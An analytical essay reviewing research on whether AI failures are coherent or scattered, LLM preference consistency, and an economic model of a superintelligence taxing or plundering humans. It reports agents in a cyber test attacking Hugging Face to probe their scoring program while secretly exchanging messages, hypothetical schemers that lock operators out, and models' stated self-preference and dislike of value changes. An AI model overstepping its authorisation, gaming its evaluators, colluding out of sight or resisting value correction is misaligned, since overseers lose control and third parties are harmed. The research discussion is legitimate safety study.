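
Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median length and found that the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. They found the same result in the software tasks when they split attempts by number of actions.

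*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* attributes the result to the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. Answers reached through long reasoning would then vary more, whoever did the reasoning. This seems a fair objection to treating the result as a fact about language models. It is a weaker objection to the forecast, because a future model that works at length on hard problems would face the same effect.

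Longer reasoning probably doesn't cause the scatter in any simple way. When the team allowed the models more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made models erratic, allowing more of it should have increased error-incoherence. More likely, an attempt gets long because the model has already run into trouble. The team counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, as a sign of self-correction, but found no clear pattern on the science questions.

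### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence also fell on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the team describes the rise as noisy.

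Bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups as the models grew. Variance shrank quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones, so on the hardest questions it made up a growing share of the error even as the total error fell. Model B in the table above could be a larger version of model A in this sense.

The team repeated the test with two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. As RobertM points out, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Llama 3's didn't rise even in the hardest group of general-knowledge questions. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

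### A toy optimiser

The team built a task that, unlike exam questions, requires a model to pursue a goal through a long series of steps. The task resembles moving a marble down the side of a long, narrow valley. A simple program moves the marble a fixed distance downhill at every step until it reaches the lowest point. The team recorded 20,000 of these descents through a four-dimensional valley and trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate the program's steps. Each model then had to guide the marble by itself for 2,048 steps, from 4,096 starting points.

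Bias here is the distance from the bottom of the valley to the marble's average final position, and variance is the spread of those final positions. Both fell as models got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This result bears most directly on misaligned AI because it compares learning the right goal with learning to pursue a goal well, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. RobertM objects that a small model leaves the marble in the wrong place because it is bad at the task, so its bias isn't a rival goal. The training also rewarded each model only for copying the next step, not for where the marble finished. If developers scored the whole path, as they do when they train a system on a year of running a shop, they would penalise the accumulated drift directly.

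The variance also has a different source than in the exam questions. The team removed randomness from the small models' output, so the same starting point always led to the same path, and the variance came from using different starting points.

### Averaging repeated attempts

If a model's errors vary randomly between attempts, averaging several attempts should cancel many of them. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

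For model B in the table above, averaging 16 independent attempts would cut the variance from 0.08 to 0.005. The total error would fall from 0.10 to 0.025, and error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.20. Model A's total error would fall only from 0.40 to about 0.31, because most of it is the same in every attempt.

Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its first attempt and start again. That is true of a payment or a deleted file, but a programming agent can often try 16 versions of a repair on separate copies of the software and submit only one. It can also draft a plan many times before acting on any of the drafts. A developer with spare computing power can therefore reduce scattered errors more easily than other kinds.

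### Objections to the study, and the replies

Hägele and colleagues published a blog post alongside the study in February 2026, and RobertM's critique covered both. He objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English describes a muddled agent. Under the study's definition, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million is almost entirely incoherent. RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals contrary to human interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent under the same definition.

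Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but thought the low-bias model would indeed be much better to face. He argued that when it pursued a goal nobody had trained into it, that goal would differ between copies and change over time.

The experiments support the first half of this better than the second, because they compare separate attempts and don't measure whether a model keeps to one aim within an attempt. In a reply to the critique, another member of the team acknowledged this and proposed the more exact name "cross-sample error-consistency". They said the team hadn't studied whether the errors within one attempt resemble each other.

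An agent that settled on a different bad aim in each attempt and pursued it to the end would score high on error-incoherence and still be dangerous every time. David Johnston, who defended parts of the study in the comments, found such an agent hard to imagine, because a system that loses its goal from one day to the next would probably also lose it in the middle of a task. His argument is less convincing for language models, because chance can send two attempts in different directions early on, and the model can then stay on course in each by rereading the plan it wrote.

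RobertM also complained that the study leaves out deceptive schemers, models that behave well during testing and pursue other goals later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer fits the framework because it reliably brings about an outcome its makers don't want, which is bias. He is right about a schemer that acts during the test, but one that waits makes only unintended mistakes in the meantime, and those may well vary at random. If the AI that supplies a city worked faultlessly for three years and then locked the operators out, a measurement in the second year would have shown it as either perfect or harmlessly erratic.

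Other commenters questioned whether variance is a fault. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look erratic to anyone scoring the moves. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the single number combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

RobertM thought the model-size results leaned against the study's emphasis, because in most of the experiments larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. Sohl-Dickstein replied that greater intelligence clearly goes with greater incoherence in two of the three settings the study highlights. But those two are the toy optimiser and the 2023 survey, whose raters disagreed about what coherence meant. The third setting, the only one with real language models, gave mixed results. The evidence supports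 his more modest claim that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, but it doesn't establish that greater intelligence makes them less coherent.

The sharpest disagreement was over superintelligence. The study argues that a language model is a dynamical system, something that moves from state to state by fixed rules, and that almost no such systems optimise for a fixed goal. RobertM replied with a passage written by the model Claude Opus 4.5, which argued that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, and that language models do so because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said the study's point was that developers have to work both to give a model the right goal and to make it pursue a goal reliably. The open question, on this view, is which of the two will still be imperfect when a very capable model fails.

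According to Johnston, many people who fear superintelligence assume that a model's skill will extend to new situations better than its good goals will. If they are right, a capable model's failures should be consistent, like those of a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Mostly inconsistent errors are some evidence against that assumption. Johnston called the study's evidence extremely weak, but thought it useful to have a way of studying the question. RobertM didn't accept even that much, because he expected both bias and variance to shrink and thought models could still be schemers whichever shrank faster.

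Sohl-Dickstein defended extrapolating by arguing that trends in model error have often held from toy systems up to the largest models, and said he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. Those trends are in total error, which falls smoothly as models grow. The share of error due to variance has changed much less regularly. It moved in different directions for easy and hard questions and, on the hardest ones, for different families of models.

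### What the team revised

Hägele and colleagues changed their wording after the criticism. Their blog post originally listed the finding that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence", and now states only that scale doesn't imply that errors will be more coherent. They had called the results evidence that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and now call them "a piece of evidence" for this. They also added a paragraph on the limits of the method, which works only where a task has a well-defined right answer. Sohl-Dickstein took the blame for the original post, which he said the team had put together too hastily.

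The revised paper also renames the metric "error-incoherence", though it uses "incoherence" in places. It still forecasts that advanced systems working on complex tasks will probably fail in inconsistent ways that serve no stable goal.

Summaries of the study often omit an exception to its forecast. In all of the team's tasks, the training objective matched what people wanted. If developers train a system towards the wrong target, Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate, because a more capable model will hit that target more reliably. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen goals and about reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

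### The growing length of tasks

One commenter on RobertM's post found the idea of growing incoherence absurd, because AI companies compete to build systems that stay on task for longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later found a flaw in its method, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

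A model that loses track of its aim every few minutes can't finish a task that takes several hours, so in the everyday sense these systems have become more coherent. This is consistent with the study, because the horizon measures how often a model fails, while error-incoherence measures how inconsistent its failures are. Suppose a model completes half of a set of ten-hour tasks. Its horizon is ten hours whether it always solves the same half and never the rest, which gives an error-incoherence of 0, or solves every task on half its attempts, which gives 0.5. Sohl-Dickstein makes the related point that companies work hard to reduce total error but don't particularly try to change how that error divides into bias and variance.

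AI systems can sometimes complete tasks much longer than those they complete reliably. On an earlier version of its tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. Its estimated 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about eleven times shorter.

Random slips at a steady rate wouldn't produce so large a gap between the two horizons. If the model failed only because it had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, and it succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes. The actual figure is 27 minutes, which suggests that some fairly short tasks contained something the model was particularly bad at, and that its failures therefore depended partly on the task and not only on luck.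 The two horizons alone can't show how consistently it failed any one task.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated that the 80 per cent horizon is also growing, doubling about every four months. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein suggested watching for intelligence and coherence to rise together, as a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment was becoming possible. They are rising together now, if coherence is judged by the everyday standard of finishing long tasks. But people also give each new model longer and harder work, and we should expect the failures in that work to be scattered, based on the study's most robust result.

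### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

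In this case, hundreds of agents took part in one unauthorised project with a recognisable purpose. That doesn't look much like the accident in Hägele and colleagues' blog post, where an AI trying to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry and the reactor melts down. In the study, "accident" means a failure that serves no consistent goal. This failure did serve a goal, although it was an accident for OpenAI in the sense that nobody there wanted it to happen.

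The incident fits the study's exception better than its forecast. An agent that wants to know how a scoring program works may be looking for a better score, and training rewards agents for better scores. If training produced that interest, the incident belongs with reward hacking, which, according to the study, should be consistent and deserves more concern from researchers. METR's finding about the agents' motives doesn't establish where those motives came from, so this is an inference.

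The incident would get a middling score on this measure, despite being an organised attack by 700 agents, because 500 others stayed out of it. If an agent that joined the attack counts as 1 and an agent that didn't counts as 0, with 0 as the right result, the average is about 0.58, the squared bias 0.34 and the variance 0.24, so error-incoherence is about 0.42.

Even that figure wrongly assumes that the agents acted independently, as the repeated attempts in the study did. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents that would have pursued different aims alone may settle on a single one once they can read what the others are doing. One incident isn't enough to tell how often that happens, and a scattered failure by a single agent is much less likely to make the news. Finding out would require running the same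 test many times, with and without contact between the agents, and comparing how often they converge on the same forbidden goal.

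## Testing language models for consistent preferences

Running a test many times can show whether AI agents behave the same way each time, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences. Researchers can test a language model's preferences by having it make thousands of choices between pairs of options. In these experiments, coherence means how closely the model's choices match a single ranking or a single set of utilities.

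*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the preferences of 23 models over 500 briefly described outcomes. In some, the model itself receives something, such as a kayak or 500,000 dollars. In others, global poverty falls by 10 per cent, an asteroid devastates the Earth, or Japan grants citizenship to some AIs. Each question gave two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, and the model had to answer with only "A" or "B". The team generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes, so that any tendency to pick the first one would cancel out.

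Nothing happens when a model picks the kayak, so these are stated preferences, or what an agent says it would choose. Revealed preferences are choices the agent has to carry out. The two often differ in humans, and later experiments tested whether they also differ in language models.

### From choices to utilities

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that represents each outcome's utility as a bell curve instead of a single number. The curve has a mean, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures its width. Each time the model compares two outcomes, it is as if it drew one number from each curve and chose the outcome with the higher number. The probability that it chooses x over y is

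P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σ²ₓ + σ²ᵧ))

where Φ converts a distance, measured in standard deviations, into a probability.

Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.40, and a horse has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The means differ by 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is 0.8. Dividing gives 0.75, and Φ(0.75) is about 0.77, so the model should choose the kayak about 77 per cent of the time. If the means stayed the same but the variances were 0.05 and 0.04, it should choose the kayak about 98 per cent of the time.

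The team found the means and variances that best matched the recorded choices, then used them to predict choices it had left out of the calculation. Good predictions are evidence that one set of utilities describes the model's choices as a whole.

### More capable models, more orderly choices

The team measured capability by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. More capable models had stronger preferences between outcomes, and these were less likely to form cycles. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than those of smaller models.

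An expected-utility maximiser must also value a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues measured each model's utility for gambles, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and compared it with this average. The gap shrank as models became more capable, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal its average utility for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances of winning.

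The team also asked questions without answer options, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time, and smaller models did so less often. This is some evidence that the rankings extend beyond the A-or-B format, although even the largest models often named something else.

One finding fits the picture of growing rationality less well. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and a different sum up to five years later. The more capable the model, the closer its answers came to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. Humans discount in a similar way, and it can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.1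 × the number of months it must wait. It will take 1,000 dollars today over 1,080 dollars next month, because 1,080 / 1.1 is only 982. If both rewards were a year further away, it would plan to wait for the larger sum (470 against 455), but once the year had passed it would take the 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that the hyperbolic curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. They didn't test whether models reverse their choices in this way, but an agent that followed the curve exactly would.

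### Lives, power and changed values

To find out how models weigh human lives, the team asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve to the answers for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, *a* measures how much the number matters, and *b* is the utility of one person. Comparing two curves gives an exchange rate. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The model ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

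These rates are alarming, but they don't show how strong the underlying preference is. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e^(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference in *b*. The rate is about ten to one when *a* is 1 and *d* is 2.3, and also when *a* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.23. If the variances add up to 1 and the model must choose between saving equal numbers of people from the two countries, it would favour one nationality 99 per cent of the time in the first case and only 59 per cent in the second. A ten-to-one rate can therefore come from a strong national bias, or from a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on how many people it saves.

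The team scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and scored coercive power, which rests on physical force, separately from other kinds. Larger models tended to rank outcomes lower when they offered more coercive power, though a few capable models were exceptions. The models moderately preferred outcomes that offered more non-coercive power, and this preference did not change with capability. These results are better for humans than Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would suggest, but developers train models to reject violence, and the answers may reflect that training.

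The results on changed values are closer to Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to keep their final goals. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which one of a model's preferences had reversed. For example, a model that now prefers a fall in global poverty to a kayak would come to prefer the kayak. Larger models showed a stronger tendency to dislike large reversals of their current preferences more than small ones. The team adds that this doesn't show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

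### Making models do what they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten companies choose tasks and then start work on them. In one experiment, each model picked one of two questions and answered it. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, and the team wrote others to resemble the subjects models choose when they can write about anything. In another experiment, each model picked and started one of two professional tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work from 44 occupations. The team cut off this work after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) to save money, but the models didn't know this would happen.

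Cycles again became rarer as capability rose. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. More capable models also had stronger preferences between questions and between professional tasks.

Wang and colleagues then let the models choose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Models picked the short version more often when the work was tedious, such as converting numbers into Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference generally grew with capability. The trend was clearest among the nine models that always reason before answering, where the correlation was 0.83, and could be due to chance among the nine that didn't reason. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

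Wang and colleagues argue that training can't easily explain several of these preferences, since companies want models that do boring work. This seems hasty, because people also dislike boring work and often say so in the text models learn from. Wang and colleagues had no human comparison group and couldn't test the models before the later stages of training, so the experiment can't distinguish preferences that arose on their own from ones the models copied.

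Requiring models to act on their choices still improves on earlier designs, because doing the task is a real consequence of the choice. Wang and colleagues criticise a 2025 study by Gu, Wang and Han for treating answers about imaginary trolley accidents as revealed preferences, since the models faced no consequences. But economists who test people this way can assume that people dislike spending an hour on a boring task, and nobody knows whether doing 80 temperature conversions involves anything a language model would want to avoid.

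### The order of the options

Many models favour the first option they are shown, or the second, whatever it is. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest such bias in the study by Wang and colleagues, favouring the first of two professional tasks by the equivalent of 257 to 1 odds. The team randomised the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first would in effect choose between the tasks at random, and about a quarter of its triplets would form cycles.

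Weaker models tended to have stronger position biases, which might explain the apparent gain in coherence. When the team left out the most biased models, the correlation for the questions weakened only to −0.60, though the result of a second test, based on the models' rank order, was no longer statistically significant. The correlation for the professional tasks was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause.

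Mazeika and colleagues interpret the same behaviour differently, as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between a car and $3,000, and answered "A" again when the team swapped the options. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both positions, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car in both. In support of their interpretation, the team found that counting answers of "A" in both orders as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities predict other choices considerably better.

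The car example is persuasive for large differences in value, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from the gaps in preferences that Thornley described. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" at every sum from 2,000 to 5,000 dollars, it would have a gap rather than be indifferent. The method records both cases as a 50–50 split, so we shouldn't take the result as evidence that the model's preferences are complete.

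Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separate a model's response to what the options are worth from its response to how they are presented. They gave twelve models menus of investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk, and required a single-token answer. For models whose workings are public, they could read the logits, the internal scores from which the model calculates the probability of each answer. For the others, they estimated the same quantities from repeated choices.

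At the standard setting, the odds between two answers are e raised to the power of the difference between their scores. If investment A scores 2 higher than investment B, the model chooses A about 88 per cent of the time. If A scores 1 higher, the model chooses it about 73 per cent of the time. The scores therefore show both which option a model favours and how strongly.

The models did very well on the economic content. Their rankings were almost free of cycles, they rejected investments that were worse in both return and risk, and their choices changed smoothly as the numbers changed. All twelve avoided risk, to different degrees. But an investment's score could change if it moved to another place in the menu, or if the menu gained a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others. The second failure violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives,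 which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

Such a change usually leaves the order of preference unchanged. If the useless third option cuts A's lead from 2 to 1, the model still favours A. If A's lead was only 0.2 and the third option cuts it by 0.5, the model switches to B. Buchanan and Foster found that the instability changes the models' choices only when two options are nearly equal in value. A seller could exploit this even if the AI's preferences contain no cycle, by adding a decoy whenever a buyer's AI is close to undecided. The loss on each sale would be small, because the two options were nearly equal, but an AI that makes millions of purchases could lose a lot in total.

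### Rewards that don't improve the work

If a model ranks one outcome far above another, we might expect it to work harder for the first. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured which religions, animal species and nationalities each model preferred to save members of, and which political policies it preferred. The rankings were orderly, and utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the rest.

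They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, as entries in a competition. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each model wrote its entries in pairs, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three other language models, which weren't told about the outcomes, compared the two entries in each pair.

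The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Adding a direct appeal for effort to one of the two prompts instead gave that entry a win rate of 76.8 per cent. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2 per cent. The models could therefore write better entries, and the judges could detect the improvement.

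The appeal for effort shows that the models weren't writing as well as they could. If they had been, a defender of the rankings could explain the equal quality of their essays by pointing out that a low-ranked outcome is often still good. An agent that would like to see either a thousand people or sixty pandas saved has reason to do its best for both. Zhou and Ackerman also found that even the prospect of saving a thousand lives led to no better work than a competition in which nothing was at stake. Larger gaps in utility didn't improve the essays either, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote.

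Another reply is that a model may not believe in the sponsor. Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because harmful consequences did affect the work. When the promised outcome was one that developers probably train models to oppose, the model's entry won only 40.5 per cent of the time against an entry written with no stated outcome. The models may have been reacting to harmful words in the prompt rather than weighing a consequence, but they evidently didn't ignore the text about consequences.

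Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned in a questionnaire aren't necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for a model that writes or translates, but less reassuring for one that makes decisions. If an AI decides which of two countries gets a shipment of medicine, a bias between nationalities can do harm without any extra motivation. The researchers themselves cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on charitable donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

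### Prices that don't add up

Companies have begun to build systems in which a language model reads a description of what someone wants and estimates how much each option is worth to them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such estimates for flights, apartments and hotel rooms agree with one another. The models estimated what a described customer would pay rather than expressing their own preferences.

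The team asked for the same information in two ways. In one question, they asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. In the other, they gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the customer to find both offers equally good.

Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay up to 300 dollars for hotel room X and 220 dollars for room Y. The hotel charges 250 dollars for X and 200 dollars for Y, so X is 50 dollars below the customer's limit and Y is 20 dollars below. The model is then asked how much the price of Y would have to change to make the two offers equally good. The answer consistent with its estimates is a fall of 30 dollars. If it answers that the price could rise by 10 dollars, that implies Y is the better offer, although its estimates favour X.

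Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions to each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked each question 15 times. They then looked for the dollar values that came closest to matching the average answers. They allowed any value for any item and assumed only that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. They divided each model's questions into nine groups. Five models failed the test in all nine, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in four.

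The typical remaining error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9 and 44.9 per cent for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, so the larger errors don't necessarily mean that models understand hotels less well. When the two kinds of question were compared directly, the answers differed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They clearly favoured different offers in 2 to 12.5 per cent of cases.

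Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest error on hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a real disagreement harder to detect. For the models that failed every group, averaging more answers wouldn't remove the inconsistency, because the averages disagree. This kind of inconsistency differs from error-incoherence, which measures the variation that averaging removes.

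People's stated prices also depend on the wording of the question, and Ford and colleagues tested no humans, so the models may be no less consistent than the customers they stand in for. The disagreement still matters for a system that acts on one set of dollar values, because its choice may depend on which question its designer used.

### Ranking, pricing and effort are different tests

A model's pairwise choices can be free of cycles even when no set of dollar values could match its prices, because a ranking contains much less information than a set of prices. If a model prefers room X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit its choices, and so do utilities of 100, 2 and 1. To give consistent prices, the model must also be consistent about how much more it values one room than another.

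The utilities in the study by Mazeika and colleagues do include the strength of a model's preferences, inferred from how reliably it picks one outcome over another. The gambles test these strengths, but they show only that the mismatch shrinks as models become more capable, not that it disappears. They also used a single form of question, whereas Ford and colleagues compared two. Both findings can hold for the same model, as with the investment menus, where the order of preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not.

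Consistent preferences need not affect effort. A wine judge may rank fifty wines consistently and work no harder when the prize is a bottle of their top choice, because the ranking describes how the judge answers questions about wine, while effort depends on what the judge wants from the work. Naming a favourite painting, as in the museum question, is also answering a question about preferences, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't conflict with the lack of any effect on essays.

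Omohundro's argument depends more on what an AI puts effort into than on how it ranks options, because his chess robot's goal guides everything it does. The experiments provide good evidence that more capable models rank options more consistently, but no evidence that a model's favourite outcomes guide the rest of its behaviour in this way. Zhou and Ackerman have some evidence that, in current models, they don't. In all of these tests, the model also chooses alone, so they can't show how it would treat another player whose choices affect its own results.

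### What else could produce an orderly ranking

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will always appear to have a preference, but forced choice alone can't explain why cycles are so rare, since random answers would produce many. The ranking also doesn't depend much on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues obtained similar utilities from GPT-4o in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and with the question placed after a long software problem.

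Low cycle rates show that a model's choices follow something like a single scale, but the scale needn't measure what the model wants. A program that always chose the outcome whose description came first in alphabetical order would never produce a cycle. More plausibly, a model might choose the outcome that people would generally consider better. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and that these estimates were more accurate in larger models. They take this as evidence that the values exist inside the model, but a model that had only learned how good people consider each outcome would probably show the same internal pattern.

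Shared training data would also explain why different models agree with each other. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggest that overlap in their training text is one cause. Wang and colleagues found that models ranked types of question in a similar order, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models. The models agreed somewhat less in how they ranked professional fields. If all the models learned from roughly the same text, finding orderly preferences in 20 of them is closer to one piece of evidence than to 20 independent pieces.

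Mazeika and colleagues reply that a bias copied from the data wouldn't have so much structure. Their own work on politicians weakens this reply. They told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and calculated utilities for each. When it answered as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the two sets of utilities had a correlation of 0.98. For Sanders and Donald Trump, the correlation was only 0.13. One model can therefore produce several structured sets of preferences, depending on whom it imitates. The preferences it expresses without such an instruction may be those of the assistant its developers trained it to play. The public uses that assistant, so its preferences still matter, but the model's preferences could change if a user persuaded it to play someone else.

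Developers can also change a model's preferences by further training. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to show chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The training changed what the model ranked highest but did not make it more likely to choose its top-ranked option, which it named in 36.6 per cent of open-ended questions before the training and 30.0 per cent after.

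## A superintelligence that can trade with humans or take from them

Suppose a superintelligence wants something that humans own, gives no weight to human welfare, and is far too strong for humans to resist. It could take the thing without paying, but the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that it would often have a reason to hold back, for the same reason that some kings and bandits did. When the paper first circulated in November 2025, the economics blog Marginal Revolution welcomed it in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) as a contribution to a literature, not the final word.

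Thompson accepts most of the assumptions that alarm people about superintelligence. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which needs zinc that humans own. He considers four situations, each with less protection for humans than the one before.

### Punishment, then flight

At first, a government can still punish the AI. The AI either buys zinc or steals it, and humans then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from buying, and least from punished theft, so its choice depends on whether humans would punish it. If a theft costs them 50, and recovering the zinc and imposing the penalty costs 20, they will punish. The AI foresees this and buys. If punishing costs 80, humans will accept the loss, and the AI steals.

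Thompson then removes the government's power but adds equally strong rival AIs that control the neighbouring areas, where humans can move some of their zinc production. The local AI can now also do what Thompson calls skimming, which means taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that humans would rather stay. He assumes that humans who lose everything once will leave for good, so the AI must compare one large haul followed by a small income with a moderate income that continues.

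Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which the AIs compete for humans by taking less from them. The competition helps humans only if some rival takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If the AIs collude, humans can't do better by moving to a rival.

### The sole ruler

In the third situation, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles to rule a territory will take less from it than bandits who are passing through. People who expect to lose everything stop producing, which leaves the settled bandit less to take later. Olson called this stake in the territory's output an "encompassing interest". An AI in the same position would tax humans instead of plundering them.

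Suppose the AI can take everything for a single gain of 100, after which humans produce nothing, or take 40 in every period. Its discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to a gain one period away compared with the same gain now. If δ is 0.9, the next 40 counts as 36 and the one after that as 32.4. The whole series is worth

40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 / (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.9 this comes to 400, so the AI taxes. With δ at 0.5 it comes to 80, so the AI takes everything. The two options are worth the same at 0.6, and taxing is worth more when δ is higher.

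In Thompson's own version, humans who have lost everything still produce a little afterwards. If S is the value of the first haul, T is the tax and s is the AI's income in each period after the haul, the AI taxes when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If the AI could still collect 20 per period after plundering its subjects, δ would have to be at least 60/80, or 0.75, for it to spare them. The more it could collect afterwards, the more patient it would have to be.

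Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be patient, because a digital mind can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But a long life doesn't guarantee patience. An AI with a δ of 0.65 would tax its subjects, but if it also saw a 10 per cent chance in each period of losing them to a rival, its effective δ would fall to 0.585 and it would plunder them instead.

An AI that cares equally about all times may still want the zinc now, because it can use it to gain more resources. If its resources double every period, plunder of 100 grows to 102,400 after ten periods, while taxes of 40 per period, invested as they arrive, grow to only 81,880. In this example, plunder always yields more if the AI's resources grow by more than two-thirds per period. Thompson's model doesn't include such investment, though a new superintelligence might grow very fast.

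Some researchers, including Thornley, suggest making AIs safer by giving them short-term interests, so that they would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson also uses the model to argue that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to leave humans anything.

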